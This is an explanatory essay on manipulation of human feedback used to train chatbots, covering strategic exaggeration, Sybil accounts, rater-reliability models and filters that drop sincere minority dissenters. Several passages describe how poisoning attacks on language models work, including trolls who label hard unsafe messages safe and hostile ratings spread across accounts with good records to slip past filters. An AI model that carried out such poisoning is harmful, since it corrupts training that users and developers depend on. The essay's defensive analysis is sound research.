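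One rater can do much greater damage. Suppose ten raters want useful answers and nobody cares about rhyme. An eleventh rater claims to love rhyme intensely, because the rhyming answer happens to contain a trace of something they do want. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a published method called Pessimistic Social Welfare can fail this way. With numbers based on their construction, the method chooses a useless rhyme, and total satisfaction drops from almost 10 to 0.01. The example works only because the eleventh rater can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. A cap on strength would prevent it, but would not prevent Ann's smaller lie.

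Raters can exaggerate even when they only choose between pairs of answers. The standard model of such choices estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. A person who picks warm answers 73% of the time appears to have a mild preference, and one who picks them 95% of the time appears to have one three times as strong. Anyone with a mild preference can therefore make it look strong by always choosing the same side.

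Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, to show that no design can avoid the problem. The theorem says that if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and is strategyproof, meaning nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, it must always choose one fixed voter's favourite. They turn an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer and each voter as a rater. A strategyproof training method would then provide a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers, whatever everyone else wants.

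A method that always follows one rater can go badly wrong, and so can a method that can only choose between two fixed answers. Suppose the first method follows one of ten raters, whose favourite answer is worthless to the other nine. Those nine all prefer a different answer, which the first rater likes almost as much. If each rater's satisfaction is measured from 0 to 1, the method produces a total of about 1 when almost 10 was available. With the second method, all ten raters may want a third answer and get almost nothing.

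Chance doesn't rescue the method, because a strategyproof method that uses chance can only be a lottery over rules of these kinds. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, and all of them like the same compromise almost as much. A random dictator picks a favourite, worth about 1 in total, and never the compromise, worth almost 10. In general, with $k$ raters,

$$\frac{\text{average satisfaction under a strategyproof method}}{\text{highest possible average satisfaction}}\le\frac{1}{k}$$

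in the worst case. For 1,000 raters that is 0.1%, but the figure describes the most unfavourable set of preferences, not a typical one. If most raters want similar things, following a random one would work fairly well.

The bound also assumes that raters may have any preferences over three or more answers, that the developer wants the highest average satisfaction, and that nobody pays raters for honesty. Other researchers have designed such payments, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical. They also assume that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Dropping this last assumption wouldn't help, because a method that had to handle more complicated preferences would still have to handle these simpler ones.

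Manipulation can be easier to prevent when preferences are restricted. If people differ only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, the median is strategyproof, meaning no one can get a length they like better by misreporting their ideal. Suppose three users want 100, 200 and 500 words. The median is 200, and the third user can't raise it by asking for 5,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea in a median-based method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption.

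Even a strategyproof rule wouldn't separate the dialect speakers from the seller of the rival grammar checker. Such a rule keeps raters from gaining by lying about their preferences, but it doesn't stop one person from counting as 100 raters. An attacker who sincerely wants the chatbot to be worse doesn't need to lie about their preferences. Under random dictatorship, the 100 accounts have a 10% chance of deciding the result, whether they belong to the dialect speakers or to the seller.

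### Information that can separate the two cases

To tell the cases apart, the developer needs evidence that is more likely in one than in the other. Suppose some pattern appears in 80% of attacks and 20% of sincere protests. Finding it multiplies the odds of an attack by four, which raises $q$ from 0.2 to 0.5. The developer who thought $A$ was $3M$ and the one who thought it was $5M$ would now both discount the ratings. Better evidence can therefore settle some decisions that would otherwise depend on values, although the real percentages are hard to find out.

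The most direct clue is whether the 100 accounts belong to 100 people. If the developer can establish this, it has ruled out a single seller with many accounts. Research on robust learning often assumes it. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), for example, assumes that honest participants can verify the source of every message, which excludes Sybil accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want better ways to certify who supplies data, ideally with proof of personhood, a unique digital identity for each human. But 100 real people may still be a paid brigade. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that even data with a verified source can't be fully trusted, because real users also want to influence what other people are shown.

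Timing can help too. If 100 thumbs-down arrive in ten minutes from accounts all created that morning, a script is a likely explanation. If they arrive over six months, the raters probably came across the answer independently. But a post on a dialect forum could bring 100 sincere people in an evening, and a patient attacker can spread the clicks out.

An account's history is harder to fake quickly. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains why history matters in systems that use contributions from only some participants in each round of training. If attackers happen to be the majority in a round, a rule that uses only that round's contributions can't reliably tell them from honest participants. For example, if 30% of a large group are attackers and each round samples ten people, attackers will be the majority in about 5% of rounds, and almost certainly in at least one round out of 100.

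In the grammar example, the developer could check whether the 100 accounts had also objected when the chatbot "corrected" other expressions from the same dialect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes treating consistency in a person's attitudes as a sign that a rating reflects a real preference. But a script can also be consistent, so consistency doesn't prove sincerity. *RobustFSM* warns that in a targeted attack, the attackers' contributions should resemble one another more than honest ones do, so a filter that keeps the most similar participants may keep the attackers. A developer that relies on users' history will also give new users less say, because they don't have one yet.

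The developer can also ask people why they clicked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests collecting richer feedback, such as three-way choices or labels that include context, because simple comparisons can hide the reasons people differ. A dialect speaker might write, "Everyone says this where I live." An attacker can have a chatbot write 100 versions of that sentence in a minute, so the number of explanations proves little. The claims in the explanations are more useful, because the developer can check them without knowing who wrote them.

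Some claims can be checked. Recordings and dialect surveys can confirm that people in Scotland say "needs washed". Once the developer knows this, the chatbot should stop calling the phrase a mistake, even if all 100 accounts turn out to belong to the seller. The developer can also run a piece of code or look up a drug dose instead of deciding whom to trust.

Facts can't settle whether a chatbot should change dialect into standard English when someone asks for corrections. A job applicant may want the change, while a novelist writing dialogue may not. The chatbot could ask which they want, which would serve both even if the developer never found out who the 100 raters were.

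## How raters are filtered and weighted by trust

A developer that can link ratings to accounts can estimate how far to trust each account, but only by comparing the account's ratings with a reference standard. This standard might be a set of known answers, the majority's ratings or a classifier's predictions. Methods for judging raters differ mainly in the standard they use, and each misjudges raters when its standard is wrong.

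The simplest way to test raters is to include questions with known answers. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), researchers at Meta, did this with hired crowdworkers in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a study of trolls. They hid a conversation with a known answer in each assignment and threw out the work of anyone who got it wrong. This is harder with ordinary users, who ask their own questions, and it doesn't help on matters of taste. Most methods therefore estimate both the answers and the raters' reliability from the ratings alone.

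### Estimating answers and reliability together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records. Several people may record the same detail about a patient differently, and nobody may know the truth. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway. Applied to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their method runs as follows:

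1. Take the majority's rating of each answer as a first guess at whether it is good.
2. For each rater, work out how often they click thumbs-up on answers guessed to be good, and how often on answers guessed to be bad.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The calculation in step 3 is

$$P(T_i=t\mid\text{ratings of }i)=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

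Here $T_i$ is the unknown true verdict on answer $i$, $\pi_t$ is how common verdict $t$ is overall, and $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of answer $i$. $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the estimated chance that rater $j$ gives rating $y$ when the true verdict is $t$.

Suppose good and bad answers are equally common. Two raters who are right 95% of the time click thumbs-down on an answer, and three who are right 60% of the time click thumbs-up. The odds that the answer is bad are (0.95/0.05)² × (0.4/0.6)³, or about 107 to 1, even though three of the five raters clicked thumbs-up.

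Dawid and Skene's method judges raters by how well they agree with one another. The majority has an advantage because the method usually starts from the majority vote, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes. But it can still overrule the majority. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which most raters are spammers and majority voting fails, but the method finds the right labels. This is possible when spammers click at random, because a few careful raters then agree with each other more than chance would explain.

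Coordinated accounts are more dangerous. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method's key assumption is that raters answer independently of each other, given the true answer. If ten accounts that each seem to be right 80% of the time give the same rating, the method multiplies ten factors of 4 and gets odds of about a million to 1. If one person controls all ten, the correct odds are 4 to 1.

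The method also assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every answer of the same kind. With two possible labels, it can't distinguish a case where every rater is honest from one where every rater is dishonest and every answer's true label is reversed. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for building training data from unreliable sources, derives its error-rate guarantee by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average.

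### A simpler model of spammers

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, simplified the model. In MACE, a rater who is trying always gives the correct answer, and a rater who is spamming follows a fixed habit, such as always choosing the first option. The chance that rater $j$ gives rating $k$ when the truth is $t$ is

$$\theta_j\,[k=t]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

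where $\theta_j$ is the chance that the rater is trying, $[k=t]$ is 1 if the rating is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\xi_{jk}$ is how often the rater picks $k$ when spamming. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on everything gets a $\theta_j$ near 0, and their clicks then have almost no effect on the estimated answers. MACE has no setting for a person who reliably gives the wrong answer. Dawid and Skene's model does, since it allows a rater to be right less than half the time.

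Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied correct answers. Its trust scores correlated with the raters' true accuracy at 0.90 or higher, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for counting how often each rater agreed with the others. MACE produced slightly more correct answers than majority voting, rising from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another. The gain was small because most of these raters were already good. MACE had a larger advantage in simulations with many spammers, where it needed fewer good raters than majority voting did. It coped better with spammers who chose at random than with those who always chose the same option. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it uses agreement among raters as its standard, though a developer can add known answers.

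Hovy and colleagues also warn against deleting the raters who agree least with the rest. Each deletion raises the measured agreement, even if the deleted rater was right, and the process has no natural stopping point until only one rater is left.

Many chatbot users rate only once or twice, which makes their accuracy hard to estimate. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, compared six models of this kind and found that those with a separate estimate for every rater can overfit when a rater has given only a few ratings. Developers can reduce this problem by pulling each estimate towards the average of all raters. If a user has given two ratings and both look wrong, the raw estimate of their accuracy is 0%. Adding the equivalent of ten ratings at the average accuracy of 80% raises the estimate to 8/12, or 67%, so the user keeps some influence until there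 is more evidence.

### Reliability inside preference tuning

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built Dawid and Skene's method into preference tuning. Several annotators compare the same two responses and choose one or call it a tie. The method estimates which response is better and gives each annotator a reliability score $q_j$, which averages their chances of being right when the first response is better, when the second is better and when the two tie. It drops comparisons it classifies as ties.

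It then gives the others different weights in training. Let $P$ be the share of the reliability scores behind one response, leaving out annotators who called a tie. The weight is

$$\tilde s=\tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right)+1\right],\qquad H=-P\log_2P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

$H$ measures disagreement, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when they are evenly split, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weight falls as disagreement rises. If five equally reliable annotators split 3 to 2, $H$ is 0.97. With $\lambda=1$, that comparison gets a weight of 0.51, while a unanimous one gets 0.88. Standard methods would give both the same weight. The weight never falls below one half, so contested comparisons count less but are not removed.

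Huang and colleagues report that this improved on several common training methods. They add that the "true" preference is a statistical summary, not necessarily the one correct answer. Even so, an annotator who often sincerely disagrees with the others will tend to get a low $q_j$.

### Filtering when each example has one rater

All these methods need several people to judge the same thing, which chatbot users seldom do. Ju and colleagues instead used a classifier as the reference standard. Users supplied short messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and the researchers aimed to train a classifier that could recognise unsafe messages even though some users lied.

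In per-example removal, the developer checks each label separately. The developer splits the data into, say, three parts, trains a classifier on two of them and uses it to predict the labels in the third. After repeating this for each part, the developer deletes every example whose label differs from the prediction and trains the final classifier on the rest. A variant keeps those examples but reverses their labels.

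Per-user removal uses the same predictions but deletes all of a user's examples if the classifier disagrees with their labels too often. If the threshold is 50% and the classifier disagrees with six of a user's ten labels, the method deletes all ten. This can discard good data, since some trolls label part of their messages correctly. The combined method therefore deletes all data from the worst users, then deletes individual suspicious examples from everyone else.

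Ju and colleagues also proposed a soft score that takes the user's record into account without condemning the whole user:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(U(x)\setminus x)$$

- $x$ is the example under consideration.
- $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label. If the user marked a message safe and the classifier puts the chance that it is unsafe at 0.6, $f(x)$ is 0.4.
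- $U(x)\setminus x$ is the set of all the same user's other examples.
- $g$ is the average of $f$ over that set.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the example itself counts compared with the user's record. At 1, the record has no effect.

The developer deletes examples that score below a threshold. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, the developer keeps the label above if the user's other labels average 0.9, which gives it a score of 0.65. If they average 0.2, the label scores 0.3 and the developer deletes it.

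Judging users by their record helps because the classifier is often wrong about single examples. Suppose it is right 70% of the time, helpers always label correctly and trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. Deleting each label that disagrees with the classifier would remove 30% of the helpers' labels and 62% of the trolls'. If each user has ten labels and the developer instead removes users with five or more disagreements, this removes about 15% of helpers and about 87% of trolls. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If it consistently misjudges how one person writes, a longer record will make its error look more certain.

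### Results with simulated trolls

In 2022, Ju and colleagues tested the methods on a benchmark they called SafetyMix. They assigned about ten real messages with known labels to each simulated user and made half the users trolls. They trained a classifier of 128 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on only 200 messages. The results are useful as an early comparison of methods, but they can't predict how well a modern filter would work.

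The table shows the final classifier's error rate, averaged over safe and unsafe messages so guessing would give 50%. "Perfect removal" means the researchers used their knowledge of who the trolls were to remove them.

| Users in the training data | No defence | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
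| Half ordinary trolls, who reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Half trolls who do the same with hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Half trolls who mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Half trolls who mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Half lazy trolls, who label 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
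| Half trolls who send only hard unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined method was best or tied for best against every kind of troll except the last. Deleting whole users without checking individual examples was generally no better than ignoring users altogether. When there were no trolls, filtering lowered performance by at most two percentage points.

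Against ordinary trolls, the combined method found 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it deleted weren't troll examples. It still cut the error from 31% to 12%, so in this test removing bad data helped more than losing good data hurt.

In the last row, filtering by user raised the error from 21% to between 28% and 38%. These trolls, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, sent unsafe messages without obvious warning signs such as swear words. Ju and colleagues suggest that the methods failed partly because the training data had no correctly labelled examples of such messages. If a classifier has seen them only with the label "safe", its labels will tend to match the trolls'. Puzzlingly, per-user removal had the highest error of all, even though it reportedly found 63% of these troll examples without deleting any others.

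Only soft bootstrapping did no harm in this case. It deletes nothing and trains on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction, and it left the error at 21%. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to use coded insults could give a thumbs-up to every one that gets past the safety filters.

### Tests on BlenderBot 3's users

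Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 527 user messages was a good response. The researchers used an existing safety classifier to predict which messages the crowdworkers would call bad. Scoring each message together with the user's other messages worked better than scoring it alone.

This is weaker evidence for filtering ratings than it may seem, because the test was for finding bad messages, and nobody checked whether the people who wrote them also gave dishonest ratings. A message could count as bad just for being off topic. Shuster and colleagues nevertheless cited the test, along with the SafetyMix results, in support of their plan to filter by user.

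Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) published evidence on the missing link between messages and ratings in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations met this test. Crowdworkers then judged some of the chatbot messages that users had rated.

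Likes were less reliable in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users had liked, compared with 92% in other conversations. But when users complained that a message was nonsensical, crowdworkers called it bad 52% of the time in adversarial conversations and 46% of the time in the others. For complaints that a message was off topic, the figures were 64% and 61%. The chatbot's messages were worse on average in adversarial conversations, which may explain the difference. Still, people who were rude to the chatbot seem to have been about as good as anyone else at spotting its common mistakes, so a filter that dropped them for rudeness would lose useful complaints.

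Meta's next version, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. Xu and colleagues trained it with a reward model that used both user feedback and crowdworkers' judgments, so the improvement doesn't show how much any filter contributed.

### Why consistent trolls can be informative

A person who always lies about a yes-or-no question is as useful as one who always tells the truth, if you know which one they are. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, applied this idea to the same safety task, using latent class analysis, a close relative of Dawid and Skene's method, to sort messages into two groups according to who gave them which label.

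In the simulations, five of 50 users labelled each of 200 messages. Diligent trolls reversed their labels and lazy trolls chose at random. When 90% of users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy, while majority voting would be right only about 2% of the time. When 90% were lazy trolls, the method did badly and sometimes lost to majority voting, because random labels provide no evidence, whereas a diligent troll's "safe" label is strong evidence that the message is unsafe.

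The sorting doesn't reveal which group is safe, because of the mirror-image problem. Ilagan used the assumption that the larger group was safe as the reference standard, and in the simulations 70% or 90% of the messages were safe. Ilagan writes that "trust has to be put somewhere", and this method trusts the chatbot to behave decently most of the time, whereas other methods trust the majority of users.

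Assuming that most answers are good would be risky for thumbs ratings. If a faulty update made most of a chatbot's answers bad and users honestly clicked thumbs-down, a method with this assumption would treat those users as diligent trolls and reverse their ratings when the developer most needed their feedback.

The method also requires a lot of work from users, who each had to label about 20 messages. Ilagan estimates that this is five times as many as Ju and colleagues' approach would need. In a real system, some of those messages would come from other people's private conversations.

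### Weights that change with a rater's record

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed updating each rater's weight after every round of training. Raters see pairs of responses and state, as a probability, how likely the first is to be the better one. The developer trains on the weighted average, releases the model and learns from customers' experience which responses they actually preferred. It then updates each weight:

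$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\left(1-a\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(r_{ij}-p_j)^2\right)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s stated probability for pair $j$, $p_j$ is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if not, $m$ is the number of pairs, and $a$ sets the size of the penalty. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. Suppose $a$ is 0.2, and one rater's average squared error is 0.1 while another's is 0.4. Their weights shrink by 2% and 8% a round, respectively. The better rater counts for nearly twice as much after ten rounds and about 24 times as much after 50.

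The squared error gives raters a reason to be honest. If a rater believes the probability is $b$ and reports $r$, the expected penalty is proportional to

$$b(1-r)^2+(1-b)r^2=(r-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

which is smallest when $r=b$. A rater who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for exaggerating to 100%. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that strategyproof methods can perform badly. Hao and Duan's raters want as much weight as possible over time, and the developer can check their reports against an outcome. In that setting the median, which can make honesty the best policy when raters care only about the result, stops working. If only the median report earns influence, everyone tries to guess what the others will say.

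Hao and Duan prove that over $T$ rounds with $N$ raters, the total squared error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. With 100 raters, the extra error could be as high as 0.46 per round after 100 rounds and 0.046 after 10,000. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is of little use for the first few hundred rounds, which would take years at one a week. In their simulation, the error per round fell towards that of the best rater, but they generated the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random.

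The method scores raters against what customers turn out to prefer. If customers enjoy flattery, a rater who objects to it will lose weight every round. The method also aims to match the single most accurate rater, which is far from the aim of open feedback.

A rater's record can measure consistency instead of accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes scoring raters on whether they contradict themselves, for example when the same question comes up later, in different words, or with the options in another order. A developer could weight each rater by the average of four such scores or by the lowest. Someone who scores 0.9 on three and 0.3 on the fourth would get a weight of 0.75 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second. Both rules require raters to answer repeated questions, which ordinary users have little reason to do.

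Any system that rewards a good record also gives attackers a reason to build one. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want weight for its own sake, but an attacker may want it in order to give dishonest ratings more influence. In the example above, an account that had behaved well for 50 rounds could rate dishonestly for a whole round and still keep 80% of its weight. Ju and colleagues' soft score has a similar weakness. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, a hostile label that the classifier rates at only 0.2 survives if the account's other labels average 0.9, because the hostile label's soft score is then 0.55.

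A targeted attack can work with as few as 100 hostile ratings, as it did on Hilel and colleagues' small model. Twenty accounts could each submit five hostile ratings hidden among 95 honest ones, and every account would look 95% reliable. To catch them, a developer would have to notice that the hostile ratings all concerned the same subject.

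## Whose ratings the filters remove

A filter that compares ratings with a reference standard finds the ones that don't match it. Some come from dishonest or careless people, and others from people who know something the standard gets wrong. If a filter often confuses the two, it protects the model partly by removing honest users' ratings.

### One rater's ten labels

Suppose a deaf user labels ten remarks as safe or unsafe. The developer checks each label with Ju and colleagues' soft score, which combines the probability a classifier gives that label with the average probability it gives the user's other labels. Six remarks are about sport and cooking, and the classifier gives each of her labels for these a probability of 0.9. The other four are about deaf people, for example "You speak so well, I'd never have guessed." She labels these unsafe because she finds them demeaning, but the classifier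 predicts "safe" and gives each of her labels a probability of 0.1.

If the label and her record count equally ($\alpha=0.5$), each label about deaf people scores

$$0.5\times0.1+0.5\times\frac{6\times0.9+3\times0.1}{9}\approx0.37$$

and each label about sport or cooking scores

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times\frac{5\times0.9+4\times0.1}{9}\approx0.72$$

A cut-off of 0.5 deletes her four labels about deaf people and keeps the other six. The developer loses the labels that could have corrected the classifier, because the remaining ones match what it had already predicted. Per-user removal can delete more. She disagrees with the classifier on 40% of the remarks, so a threshold of 30% deletes all ten of her labels.

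Giving her record more weight helps her here. With $\alpha=0.2$, her labels about deaf people score 0.53 and the filter keeps them. But if six of the ten remarks had been about deaf people, her record would look worse, and at the same setting the filter would delete all her labels, including those on sport and cooking. People who mostly rate the subject they know best are therefore most at risk of losing all their labels. A troll who submitted the same ten labels would get the same scores.

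Ju and colleagues' benchmark couldn't reveal this kind of loss. They created its trolls by changing labels they treated as correct, so nobody in the test sincerely disagreed with those labels.

Critics of filtering who worry about cases like this one claim that filters remove sincere dissenters, that these dissenters come disproportionately from minorities, and that the trained model then serves those minorities worse. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the third.

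### Sincere dissenters among the people removed

Researchers who collect ratings often remove people for disagreeing too much with the majority. *DynaSent* (2020), a dataset for recognising positive and negative sentiment, removed workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. The researchers thought this mainly improved the labels, but acknowledged that it could introduce unwanted biases and that they didn't know exactly why the workers disagreed. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, removed everyone who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time, after finding several prolific workers who labelled posts without reading them. Someone who agreed with the majority on six labels out of ten would pass both filters.

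To test whether such filters remove the right people, researchers need data in which someone has identified the spammers by other means and kept their answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's creators had flagged 19 of the raters as unreliable. In the other, 207 workers on Amazon's crowdwork site, 40 of them known spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work.

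Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with three methods. MACE estimates how often a rater is trying, and Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond chance. CrowdTruth also rewards agreement but penalises a rater less for disagreeing about ambiguous cases. For comparison, the researchers also gave each rater a random score. They then removed the lowest-scoring raters in increasing numbers.

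On the survey, no filter sorted spammers from honest workers more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises this accuracy by as much as removing an honest worker lowers it, so at every cut-off, at least half of the people the filters removed were honest. On the chatbot ratings, MACE and kappa beat removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

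Removing more people also distorted the average of the remaining ratings. Fleisig and colleagues compared the average ratings after filtering with those of all the honest raters. On the survey, the difference changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of workers, and then it grew. CrowdTruth distorted the chatbot ratings much sooner. The distortion probably grows because the very lowest scorers include some obvious spammers, while above them spammers and honest people score alike. A filter that removes people beyond the lowest scorers starts removing them mainly because their opinions are far from the average.

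Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing less than 5% of raters. This does little harm to honest dissenters, but it leaves most spammers in the data. Five percent is about six people in the first dataset and ten in the second, so even a perfect filter would leave 13 spammers in the first and 30 in the second.

The filters work poorly partly because they test for agreement, and a common kind of spammer can agree with other raters more often than honest raters do. Suppose 60% of raters consider each conversation safe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. A typical honest rater, who has a 60% chance of calling any conversation safe, agrees only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), and a person who is always in the minority agrees 40% of the time.

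Tests with simulated spammers confirmed this. All three filters did reasonably well against spammers who clicked at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed against those who always gave the most common answer. MACE caught all of these in the chatbot data but failed on the survey, where the most common answer was the same for most questions, so spammers who always gave it looked competent.

Most of the real spammers were indistinguishable from honest raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. This finding may partly reflect how the spammers were identified. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), who collected the chatbot ratings for *DICES Dataset*, flagged people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Anyone flagged for repeating a label will necessarily look less random than an honest rater.

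These results come from paid raters, who can earn more by clicking quickly. Unpaid chatbot users have little reason to rush, and attackers want a particular result, so their ratings differ from both random and lazy clicking. For live ratings, the first claim therefore rests mainly on logic. Any filter that trusts people less when they disagree with its standard will discount an honest person who disagrees often enough, but nobody outside the companies can say how many users this affects.

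A developer can check for carelessness without looking at opinions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence such as the time a rater spends and their answers to test questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that set out to collect diverse preferences but still removed more than 350 annotators. It used attention tests and required annotators to explain some of their choices in writing (28% of them in the main phase). Someone with an unusual opinion can pass such checks, but so can a patient attacker, and few chatbot users would write a paragraph to justify a thumbs-down.

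### How far disagreement follows group lines

Members of different groups rate harmful language differently on average. Aroyo and colleagues cite a finding by Goyal and others that African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people in neither group. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) cite studies that link disagreement about offensiveness, politeness and toxicity to gender, race, age and region. They also point out that in some datasets these characteristics explain very little.

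For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from a regression on a five-point scale, so it probably refers to the odds of a higher rating, not the average score. Black participants rated the responses as more sensitive and emotionally aware than White participants did, but race and politics made no significant difference to the toxicity ratings.

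Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a particular response.

Differences in average ratings can make a filter remove minority raters at a higher rate, even when most of the raters it removes belong to the majority. Suppose a minority is 10% of raters, and a filter removes 20% of minority raters and 10% of everyone else. Minority raters would make up only 18% of those removed, so a developer who looked only at that share could easily miss the difference in rates.

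Published counts of removed raters are rare and don't show a consistent pattern. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied CrowdTruth to Americans' ratings of offensive comments. Among raters of comments on cable news videos, it removed eight Democrats, nine Republicans and eight independents. Among raters of a sample from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it removed three Democrats, twelve Republicans and two independents.

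The twelve Republicans may have been careless or sincere, and the number removed also depends on how many Republicans were in the pool. But removing them changed what the data appeared to show. Before filtering, Republicans agreed with one another less than members of the other two groups did, scoring 0.19. After filtering, they scored 0.31, slightly above the others. Someone who saw only the filtered data would conclude that Republicans were the most united group on toxicity. Pandita and colleagues warn that CrowdTruth is designed to dissolve disagreement.

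For race, the numbers in Aroyo and colleagues' dataset allow a comparison between the people they recruited and the people they kept.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |

With so few people, the racial differences could easily be due to chance, and they don't suggest that minorities lost more raters. The gap between men and women is larger. But these checks tested for speed and repetition, so the table can't show whom a filter based on disagreement would have removed.

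The second claim is therefore plausible on subjects that a group's members see differently because of their experience, as in the deaf user's case, but it is unproven as a general rule. There is almost no direct evidence about live ratings, because a developer that doesn't record its users' race or dialect can't count how many ratings its filters remove from each group.

### Whether the trained model serves them worse

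Models treat some groups' language worse, whatever the cause. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 popular reward models and reported a bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Reward models guide a chatbot's training, so this bias could teach the chatbot to avoid the dialect or to answer its speakers less well.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found a less consistent pattern. The researchers compared reward models' scores for pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in the dialect. Most models favoured one overall, but every model preferred standard English on some topics and the dialect on others. Among models from the research institute AI2, the average gap went from 0.41 in favour of standard English to 0.19 in favour of the dialect after instruction tuning (training to follow requests). The models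 also scored words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English, so the bias can't be explained simply by low scores for dialect words.

Neither study traces the bias to the filtering of raters. The bias could also come from the text a model learned from before anyone rated its answers, or from the raters the developer kept.

Ali and colleagues trained copies of seven small models on ratings from different groups and found that the choice of raters can change a model. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity results 3.4 percentage points better than training on men's. For emotional awareness, liberals' ratings produced results 5.0 points better than conservatives', and White raters' produced results 4.7 points better than Black raters'. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Discarding disagreement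 may therefore make a model worse by an ordinary measure, apart from the question of which group it serves.

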